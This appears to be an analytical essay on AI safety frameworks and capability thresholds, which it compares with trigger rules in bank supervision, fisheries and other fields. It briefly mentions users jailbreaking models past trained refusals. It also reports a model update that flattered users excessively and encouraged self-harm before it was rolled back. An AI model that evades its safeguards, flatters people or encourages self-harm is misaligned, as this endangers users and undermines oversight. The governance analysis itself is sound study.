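# What AI capability thresholds can learn from trigger rules in other fields

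## How trigger rules work and how AI developers came to use them

A trigger regime is a rule, set in advance, that calls for a stated response when an indicator crosses a stated line. Supervisors close banks whose capital has fallen too low, fishery managers shut fishing grounds when fish stocks shrink, and stock exchanges stop trading when prices drop too far in a day. People write such rules because they don't trust themselves or others to judge well later. Closing a bank hurts identifiable people today, while the people it protects will never know they escaped a loss, so an official who decides case by case has a strong reason to delay.

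Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made similar promises. A typical one is that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model. These promises are little more than three years old, but regulators have decades of experience, much of it disappointing, with trigger rules in older fields such as banking and fishing. Some of that experience may not apply to AI, which differs from those fields in ways that directly affect whether a trigger works.

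### The six parts of a trigger regime

The parts of a trigger rule are easiest to see in banking. A bank lends out mostly other people's money. Its capital is what would remain for the owners if the bank sold everything it has and paid everyone it owes. Losses come out of capital first, and once capital is gone they fall on depositors or on the public fund that insures deposits. In the 1980s American supervisors let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, and the eventual cost grew. Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which sets out what supervisors must do as a bank's capital shrinks.

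Suppose a bank has assets of $1 billion and capital of $60 million, and then loses $45 million on bad loans. It now has $15 million of capital against $955 million of assets, or about 1.6 per cent. That ratio is the indicator, the quantity that supervisors watch. The line for the most severe stage of the American rule is 2 per cent. The determination is the formal decision on whether the bank has crossed that line. The bank reports its own figures every quarter, but supervisors can inspect the loans and mark them down, and their finding overrides the bank's. The determination is therefore independent, meaning that it belongs to someone other than the party that must bear the response.

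The response is closure, which means the supervisor must normally place the bank under a receiver or conservator within 90 days. An override is a decision to withhold or soften the response even though the indicator has crossed the line. The 1991 Act permits an override only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the public insurer of deposits, agrees and the supervisor documents why another course would be better. Closure is therefore a binding default, a response that takes effect unless an authorised body acts to stop it. The sixth part is the enforcer, whoever can impose the response on a party that resists. For banks this is again the supervisor, who has the legal power to take the bank away from its owners.

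Milder measures start well above 2 per cent. A bank with somewhat too little capital must submit a plan to rebuild it and faces limits on its growth. Measures that become stricter as the indicator worsens are called graduated responses.

Even a capital ratio depends on an estimate of what the bank's loans are worth, and people with an interest in the result supply much of that estimate. If the managers in the example can persuade the examiners that the bad loans will cost $35 million instead of $45 million, the ratio comes out at 2.6 per cent and the bank stays open. People who object that AI capability is hard to measure should compare it with bank accounting as it is practised, rather than with something as exact as a thermometer reading.

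Three other fields used trigger rules before AI developers did. In public budgeting, a 1985 American law required automatic cuts to many federal programmes if the projected deficit exceeded a yearly target. Fishery managers follow harvest control rules, which lower the permitted catch as the estimated fish stock declines, often to zero below a set limit. American stock exchanges stop trading for the day if the S&P 500 share index falls 20 per cent from the previous day's close.

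### If-then commitments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first AI rule of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. A later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The 2023 text sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Since October 2024, an ASL has meant only a set of safeguards matched to a level of model capability. Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not have the safeguards ready in time, but it dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026.

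The primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) states the general idea, which Karnofsky helped develop in 2023. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. The level of dangerous ability that activates the promise is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

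In his worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Once a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice out of it. The developer must also store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both conditions are needed because users could "jailbreak" the models of 2024, using certain patterns of dialogue to get past the refusals the developer had trained in, and anyone who held the weights could train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably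 means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Part of the attraction was political. Karnofsky argued that someone who thought such a model was imminent and someone who thought it would never come could sign the same promise, because the sceptic would expect to pay for little beyond testing. The promise also gave testers something definite to test for and companies a reason to hire security staff before they needed them. But the compromise is easiest to keep while the threshold is hypothetical. Once the evidence turns ambiguous, the same two people have to agree on whether the threshold has been crossed, which the promise alone does not settle.

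Karnofsky acknowledged that X would be hard to observe. The ideal test would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had the same equipment but no model. The difference between the groups would be the model's uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with the model than without it. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, but such studies are expensive and take months. Most testers in 2024 therefore asked models questions about chemistry and biology, which is a strictly easier task than helping someone make a weapon. A model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Results also depend on elicitation,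 the effort to draw out a model's full ability during testing, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another or with extra tools. Karnofsky's partial remedy was a buffer, under which the developer acts when tests suggest that the tripwire is close, without waiting for proof that the model has reached it.

The "if X, then Y" form includes an indicator, a line and a response. Compared with the bank rule, it leaves out who decides whether the line has been crossed, who may override that decision and who enforces it. The omission was perhaps reasonable in 2024, because Karnofsky treated voluntary promises partly as a prototype for regulation.

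The form still spread quickly. By September 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have broadly similar frameworks by the AI summit in France in early 2025. About a dozen companies, including Meta and Microsoft, later published safety frameworks, which set out a developer's capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one.

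### How three companies fill in the parts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December, contains four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. As indicators, the company uses any evidence it finds relevant, and it says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its own experts assess the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the determination. The policy lists responses in two columns: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks the whole industry should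 do but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic commits to delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. The policy has no separate override, because the same two officers judge whether the benefits justify the risks. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints board members, only if their case relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from rivals' models. No outside body enforces the policy, but outside reviewers must comment on certain heavily redacted reports, and a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

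OpenAI's rule looks more like the bank's. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and the framework prescribes a halt until the company has specified which safeguards would suffice. OpenAI first gave this rating to its model Astra, in *Path to Astra*. The halt is a firmer default than anything in Anthropic's present text, but the people who run the business can set it aside. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board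 oversees the process. Public authorities have gained some influence, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with new Californian and European rules. The framework itself dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise it again to connect safeguards across training and deployment.

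Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and introduced them in its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework. Karnofsky noted that the first version listed possible security and deployment measures but didn't assign them to particular levels, which left the response to be worked out case by case. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put deployment or development on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. The second option in effect allowed the company to override the pause. Revisions in February and September 2025 kept the basic design, added recommended security levels for individual capability levels, and gave internal governance bodies the job of approving response plans. Google therefore still decides internally whether a model has reached a level and whether to relax the response.

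### Five differences from the older regimes

None of the three companies has copied the bank rule's two most important features, the independent determination and the binding default that is hard to override. They could adopt both, but whether that would help depends on five disanalogies, or differences between two regimes that may stop a lesson from one applying to the other.

Measurement of AI capabilities is still immature. Bank examiners argue about what loans are worth, but they agree on what a capital ratio is. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had said on its policy page that its assessments of an earlier version were more subjective than it would like. In November, the company determined that it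 had met the threshold. According to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

**Self-assessment.** AI developers mostly supply the evidence about their own models and also decide whether a threshold has been crossed, whereas a bank supplies its figures but does not rule on them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer's disagreement is a public comment and does not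 change the company's determination.

**Racing.** When a supervisor closes one bank, the others remain under the same rule, but an AI developer that pauses has no assurance that its rivals are similarly bound. Anthropic gives this as its reason for separating its own plans from its advice to the industry, arguing that if careful companies stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that good practice spreads through competition for staff and customers, but he also calls the commercial race to the bottom very real and now wants legislation that would limit the pace. Fishing boats also race each other for fish, so fisheries may be a better guide than banks on this point.

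**No outside body enforces Anthropic's policy.** Anthropic (2026) called it a voluntary framework when announcing the February rewrite, and the company's own board can amend it. The company has still shown restraint without being forced to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. But Anthropic can also resume releases at its own discretion. Congress could similarly rewrite the law that set its deficit targets.

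Bank supervisors work from quarterly reports and have 90 days to close a failed bank. That timetable suits a balance sheet, but AI models change faster. Anthropic at first tried to test its models every three months. It missed that deadline once, by three days, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months because rushing made the testing worse. METR's review of the mid-July models came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered, and the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out four days later.

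## When a lesson from one regime holds in another

The five differences between AI and the older regimes do not by themselves show that the older lessons fail. Any two regimes differ in many ways, and most of the differences do not stop a lesson from holding in both. Researchers in education, medicine and statistics face the same problem when they apply a result from one setting in another, and some have worked out ways to identify the differences that matter.

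### Supporting factors

In 1985 Tennessee began a randomised trial of class sizes in the first years of school. Pupils in the smaller classes did better, and minority and inner-city children gained two or three times as much as their peers. A decade later California, which had come last of 39 states in a national assessment, cut class sizes statewide within a year. The programme cost $1 billion at first and later $1.6 billion. Bassey (2013), in *Book Review*, reports that by 2002 evaluators had found no conclusive link between smaller classes and achievement.

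The Tennessee trial of smaller classes was sound, but only schools with spare rooms took part, and they had no shortage of qualified teachers. When California cut class sizes, it needed 12,000 more teachers at once, hired many who were unqualified, and took rooms away from music, special needs and child care. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) argues that a policy works only in combination with supporting factors like these, so its success in one place is no reason to expect success in another until someone has checked that the factors are present there too. *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy* (Cartwright and Stegenga, 2011) illustrates this view of causes, which is an old one in philosophy, with a lighted match that makes a bonfire only together with a good stack of logs and brush. It adds that a policy can destroy its own supporting factors, as California's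 did when the rushed hiring lowered the quality of teaching.

Hardie and Cartwright recommend a horizontal search for everything else that had to be in place for the policy to work, and a vertical search for a description of the policy general enough to fit both settings. In Tamil Nadu, a nutrition programme gave poor mothers food, or money for food, along with lessons on how to use it, and nutrition improved. The same programme failed in Bangladesh, where the mother-in-law controlled the household's food and had not attended the lessons. Unlike "help the mother", the broader description "help whoever runs the household" would have held in both places.

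To find the right description, you have to know how the policy produces its effect. A camera meant to deter car thieves has to be visible, while one meant to help police catch them has to be hidden and have police nearby. A trigger rule could work by frightening bank owners into raising capital early or by forcing a reluctant official to act at a later stage, and these mechanisms need different conditions.

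### Which differences can be ignored

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the problem a mathematical form. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. To put invented figures on it, suppose the treatment helps 40 per cent of younger people and 20 per cent of older people. If 70 per cent of people in Los Angeles are young, it helps 34 per cent of them overall. If only 40 per cent of New Yorkers are young, it should help 28 per cent of them. In symbols:

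P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here do(x) means giving the treatment, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The difference in age matters, but researchers can correct for it if people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

Now suppose the researchers recorded people's language skills instead of their ages, and New Yorkers scored differently. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles and just learn the language earlier, the difference has no bearing on the treatment, and the Los Angeles result still holds. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers can tell which case they are in only if they know why the cities differ. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim treat the transfer of results as a causal question that statistics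 alone cannot answer.

Pearl and Bareinboim's method uses a diagram of the causes, with a mark on every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it is the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since listing dangers looks prudent and stating an assumption invites attack. The usual objections to comparing AI with banking are threats in this sense. Anyone who wants to use the comparison has to state an assumption that would permit it, such as that people who gain from a favourable reading will skew it, whether they run a bank or an AI company.

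Another of their examples applies directly to indicators. Once a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers rush to sell substances that lower cholesterol, and researchers then have to reassess the link in a changed population. A capital ratio is likewise a proxy for a bank's health. Once a low ratio triggers closure, managers have a reason to raise it in the cheapest way, even if that leaves the bank no healthier.

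The mathematics requires experimental results from the first setting, and regulators don't assign closure rules to banks at random. For trigger regimes, the method can therefore guide thinking but can't produce numbers. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes a simpler method that the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed for officials short of time. Officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers a historical parallel, they list its likenesses and differences, and May advised further discussion unless they could name at least three of each. Neustadt and May's model was the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Kennedy's advisers examined parallels before relying on them and dropped weak ones such as the Suez Crisis.

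May's rule of listing likenesses and differences guards against unexamined parallels, but counting likenesses doesn't show which ones matter. The comparison between banks and AI developers passes the rule easily. Both report their own figures, gain from delay and can harm outsiders, and they differ in measurement, competition and enforcement. That list is a useful starting point, but it doesn't settle whether to copy the bank rule.

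### Three questions, tried on bank capital

Anyone who wants to copy a feature of an older regime can use these ideas as a test. What mechanism made the feature work? What did the mechanism depend on? Does AI have each of those things, or a substitute that could do the same job? A difference between the regimes matters only if it affects the mechanism or something the mechanism depends on. Banks hold loans and AI developers hold software, for instance, but that hardly affects whether an official puts off an unpopular decision.

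One claim from bank regulation is that fixed capital ratios make supervisors act. Nieto and Wall (2006), in *Preconditions for a successful implementation of supervisors´ Prompt Corrective Action*, asked what European countries would need before they copied the American bank rule of 1991. American supervisors were lenient in the 1980s even though they already had the power to take many of the measures in that rule. The rule removes much of their choice. It also requires an inspector general to report on any failure that causes a material loss, which exposes the supervisor to criticism. Bank owners change their behaviour too, because if they know that the supervisor must seize a bank while it still has some value, they have a reason to raise capital or sell the bank first.

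All of this depends on accurate figures. In the 1980s supervisors let savings institutions leave losses from rising interest rates out of their capital figures, and in some cases discouraged large banks from recognising losses on loans to developing countries. Nieto and Wall conclude that the 1991 rule would not have forced supervisors to recognise such losses any sooner. When South Pacific Bank failed some years after the rule took effect, the inspector general found that the bank had overstated its capital for several years by setting aside too little for bad loans.

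For the rule to work, someone must also have the legal power to close a bank and a workable way to do it. The economists George Benston and George Kaufman, whose 1988 proposal inspired the rule, expected the insurer to keep a seized bank running or sell it, and to liquidate it only as a last resort. Having these alternatives to liquidation makes closure easier to order. Mayes, in *Corrective Action In Europe*, wrote during the financial crisis that most countries still needed a satisfactory special regime for handling failed banks. For banks that operate across borders, supervisors from several countries would also have to share information and make decisions together (Mayes, Nieto and Wall, 2007).

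Finally, somebody has to pay for delay. Congress had appropriated almost $143 billion for failed savings institutions by 1989, and the separate fund that insured bank deposits was running out by the early 1990s. The 1991 Act therefore required supervisors to limit the insurer's losses and to judge any alternative to closure by those losses. The insurer bore the cost of waiting and had a say in the decision.

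So the original claim was too simple. Fixed ratios push supervisors to act if the ratio falls in time, the law lets them close the bank, and an insurer stands to lose from waiting. Even in the United States, which met all three conditions in some form, the record is mixed. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies of the financial crisis which found that average losses from bank failures were higher than before the rule.

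AI has, at best, weak versions of these supports. Its indicators are still unsettled, and outside testers such as METR could substitute for bank examiners only if their findings were more than advisory. None of the three developers' frameworks lets an outsider take control of a model or provides a way to keep it running for customers in the meantime. No fund pays out when a developer waits too long. Liability law might create one, since nuclear law often makes plant operators liable and requires them to carry insurance. But insurers would struggle to price harms that have hardly ever happened. Copying banking's fixed line into a safety framework would therefore not be enough to reproduce its effect.

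The warning from the 1980s is easier to apply to other regimes than the remedy is. It applies wherever the people who judge an indicator gain from a favourable reading and have some room to produce one. Both conditions hold at AI companies that decide for themselves whether their models have reached a capability threshold.

### The dispute over borrowing from other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines industries that limit risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits apply to harm directly, whereas a capability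 threshold applies to only one cause of harm.

Even so, Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use risk limits to inform their decisions and help set capability thresholds, without letting the limits determine either. Aviation has good accident statistics, but AI has few past incidents, so estimates of its risk come mostly from models and expert judgement, and a company facing a strict limit would have a reason to produce low estimates. This reasoning amounts to the three-question test, and it supports borrowing the idea of a risk limit without letting the limit settle the decision. Older industries were often less careful about what they borrowed. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from one another, and for accidents that kill 1,000 people the acceptable yearly probability still ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

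*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)* borrows institutions from other fields, taking independent review from clinical trials and mandatory incident reporting from aviation. It concedes that both comparisons are imperfect, because AI capability changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure than about the outcome of a drug trial. It still treats both fields as useful examples of what mature AI evaluation could look like.

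Sceptics think the differences are more fundamental. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They also argue that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments do not agree about the danger. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) raises a related doubt about safety cases, the structured arguments that operators present to regulators to show that a plant is safe. It cites a few attempts to extend safety cases to AI in industries regulated this way, but these concern hypothetical systems, and nuclear applications may demand more certainty than the method can deliver.

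Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, warn of what will fail and make ambitious proposals thinkable, and we also learn something if we find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weak one for copying nuclear rules, because a binding default has to work in its new setting, and the similarities between the two fields matter for that.

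In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI has a great deal to learn from safety engineering, but accuse developers of taking its vocabulary, including "safety case" and "red-teaming", without the standards behind it. In the older fields, elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much risk the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends once the risk has been quantified. AI companies both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that developers use talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. That is harder to establish, but their point about who decides what risk is acceptable doesn't depend on it.

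Everyone in this dispute relies on a small, unrepresentative set of cases. After the American housing collapse, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, commentators blamed regulatory agencies that had to pursue goals besides regulation. But we can't tell from three disasters how many agencies with the same structure had none. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan tested the commentators' explanation with statistics as well as case studies, challenged it, and found that combining missions in one agency can sometimes be better than separating them. That finding is a reason for caution about Nieto and Wall's view that bank supervisors should focus primarily on the insurer's losses.

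Rules that survive also attract study, but they may have survived by luck. Only one American bank failed in 1997, six years after Congress passed the bank rule, but the economy was strong and none of the largest banks came under enough strain to test the rule. A fairer sample would include agencies that had mixed missions but no disasters, and trigger rules that legislatures repealed before anyone studied them.

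## Models of irreversible and recoverable harm

Regulators can usually improve a trigger rule after it fails, as long as the failure leaves something to protect. Congress had that chance after the savings institutions failed in the 1980s. The chance to fix a rule for AI would depend on whether the harm was recoverable, and economists have some simple models of the difference this makes.

### Where to draw the line

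Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and that failing to act costs L if harm follows. If the probability of harm is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than C, so the line sits at

p\* = C/L

This rule is best known from weather forecasting, where it shows how likely a storm must be before precautions are worth their cost. If the cost of precautions (C) is 1 and the loss (L) is 10, the threshold probability is 10 per cent. If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, which is finer than any present capability test can resolve. A test of an AI model produces a score, and people then judge what the score implies about the probability of harm. Suppose their estimates range from 0.05 to 2 per cent. With a loss of 10, everyone agrees that the developer need not act, because the whole range is below the threshold. With a loss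 of 1,000, the threshold falls inside the range, so the test does not settle whether the developer should act.

Safety frameworks address losses on that scale. If a delay cost a developer $1 billion and the harm would cost $500 billion, which OpenAI's framework would count as severe, the delay would be worthwhile if the probability of harm were above 0.2 per cent.

A threshold this low also produces many false alarms. Of 1,000 models that each have exactly a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, about 999 would do none. A developer that held all of them back would be following the rule correctly, but in almost every case it would prevent no harm. Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem, which gives everyone involved a reason to relax the rule.

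The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If the safeguards work only half the time, the threshold for acting doubles. The formula also treats the decision as final, with no chance to learn more before choosing.

### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed why the chance to learn more matters. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using the example of a tract of wild land. A planner can build on it now or leave it and decide again later, but she can't restore it once she has built.

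Suppose, with invented figures, that building now brings a gain of 2 in the first period. In the second period, a built-up site will be worth either 10 or −8 with equal odds, an average of 1. Wild land is worth nothing in either period. If the planner waits, she will know which outcome is coming before she has to choose. Half the time she will build and gain 10, and half the time she will leave the land alone, for an average of 5. Building now brings an average of only 2 + 1 = 3, so she should wait. A planner who works only with averages would build now, because she would expect just 1 from building later.

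The difference between the 5 she can expect if she learns first and the 1 she would expect if she had to plan on averages is the option value. In symbols, with B₀ as the later value of wild land and B₁ as the later value of built land:

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

Here E means the average over possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because a planner can always ignore what she learns, but it can be too small to affect her decision. If building now brought 5 instead of 2, for example, she should build at once. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, used the averages anyway.

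He also points out that postponing has this value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. A developer that pauses therefore gains option value only if it studies its model during the pause. A pause that ends once the developer has answered the question also sacrifices less than giving up the model for good, which lowers C and justifies acting at a lower probability of harm.

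### Irreversible losses on the other side

Irreversibility can also be an argument against precautions, because they cause irreversible losses too. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since time runs only one way. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody can get those years back. He thinks people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean either that we should pay to keep our options open, or that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from what we might get in exchange. The second idea is hard to fit into the C/L rule, which needs both quantities in the same unit.

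Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) describes a case in which both acting and waiting have irreversible costs. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives adopting the policy at once a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But a government that waits ten years has an even chance of never needing to spend the money. The expected saving from delay is $1.33 billion and the extra pollution costs $1.24 billion, so waiting is slightly better.

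If the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the cost of the extra pollution rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act at once. But if the damage is more uncertain, and will turn out to be either $0 or $40 a ton, waiting is better even with the slower decay, because the government avoids a larger regret if the damage turns out to be $0. Uncertainty therefore does not always favour precaution. However, Pindyck's case for waiting depends on the government still being able to stop the pollution after ten years.

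A pause in AI development causes some of these losses. The developer can lift the pause, but it can't recover the lost revenue, and patients who needed an earlier medical discovery can't get the time back. These losses mostly stop growing when the pause ends, with the serious exception of cases where a less careful rival has meanwhile taken a lasting lead.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using more of it and by letting time pass. More use may spread a dangerous technology permanently, while waiting delays the gains from a safe one. The firm in charge bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee across every kind of firm they allow. This policy caps how far the firm may scale up in each period, and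 the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon midway. The result supports limiting the size of each step instead of waiting for a single threshold to be crossed. But the model has only one firm, which cannot break the cap, so it leaves out racing between firms and weak enforcement.

### Learning from a missed trigger

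Irreversibility also affects how regulators can improve a rule. Suppose they should act at a 10 per cent chance of harm but misread their indicator and act only at 20 per cent. If each loss is 10 and the victims recover, the regulators will soon notice the mistake, because nearly 20 of every 100 cases just below their threshold will end in harm. They can then lower the threshold before the next 100 cases.

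A regime that guards against permanent harm can't rely on learning from missed triggers, because the first one may destroy the thing it protects. Bank supervisors can learn from a failure even though the failed bank doesn't come back, because thousands of other banks remain and supervisors can treat them differently. AI has had few episodes of any kind to learn from, so its regimes would have to rely on near misses and experience in other fields.

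### The collapse of the northern cod

The northern cod fishery, off Newfoundland and Labrador, shows what happens when managers act late and have only one stock to protect. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when European trawlers took most of the fish. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles. Its managers aimed to limit the catch to about a fifth of the stock or less each year, and believed they were succeeding.

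By late 1988, new data and better methods showed that fishing had been killing cod at at least twice the planned rate since 1977. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, wrote that the government's scientists had been lulled by "false data signals" and were too committed to the idea that their strategy was working. Inshore fishermen had been openly sceptical for years.

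*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing for the Canadian Parliament, records that federal scientists suggested cutting the quota to 125,000 tonnes in January 1989, but the fisheries minister set it at 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses". A year later Harris's panel called for an urgent reduction in fishing, but the minister declined to cut the 1990 quota further because of the hardship it would cause. By mid-1992 the spawning stock was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. On 2 July the government announced a moratorium, which it expected to last two years.

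The moratorium lasted 32 years. It put about 30,000 people out of work, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a fisheries science website, and cod numbers stayed dangerously low for decades. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes and gives a 70 per cent probability that it is in the "Healthy Zone". The department acknowledges that it has also lowered its zone boundaries, which makes the recovery look better than the growth in fish alone would justify. In June 2026 the government set a commercial quota of 59,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected that the recovery was still fragile.

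It is harder to say how much an earlier cut would have helped. Fishing was not the only cause of the collapse. The water was unusually cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that between 1992 and 1994, deaths from causes other than fishing reached a rate that would leave fewer than one adult cod in ten alive after a year. An earlier cut would probably have left more spawning fish to face those years, but nobody can show that it would have prevented the collapse. Even Harris's independent panel, which was right about the direction, saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival in 1990. The case is better evidence that stopping a harmful activity may not reverse the harm.

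Investment made the late cuts harder. In 1982 a government task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987, which the fishery never approached. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) concludes that optimistic long-term forecasts can contribute to overfishing by encouraging people to build too much fishing capacity. The OECD gives fishing fleets as a standard example of investment that owners can't easily convert to another use. Under the C/L rule, every new boat raised the cost of cutting the quota, and so raised the probability of collapse that a minister would tolerate. An AI developer that has spent heavily expecting to release a model is in a similar position.

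### Which AI harms can anyone undo?

How reversible AI harm is depends first on where the model is. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights for anyone to download. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

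Developers cannot recall stolen weights either. A thief may keep them private, which limits their spread, but the developer may then not know that they were stolen. The trigger therefore has to take effect before weights are published or stolen, through a decision not to publish or through better security.

Some of the damage a model causes is permanent, even if its developer can withdraw the model. A company can restore its computers from backups after an AI-assisted attack, and a bank can refund a customer who lost money to fraud. But deaths from a weapon that a model helped to build cannot be reversed, and whoever received the instructions still has them after the model goes offline. A hosted model that could help with such a weapon therefore needs a very low threshold, even though its developer can switch it off at any time.

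Withdrawing a hosted model may also protect people only briefly. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to 12 months, so after one company withdraws a capability, another may soon offer it for download. Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. With open weights, these increases accumulate like Pindyck's pollutant, except that copies of the weights don't decay.

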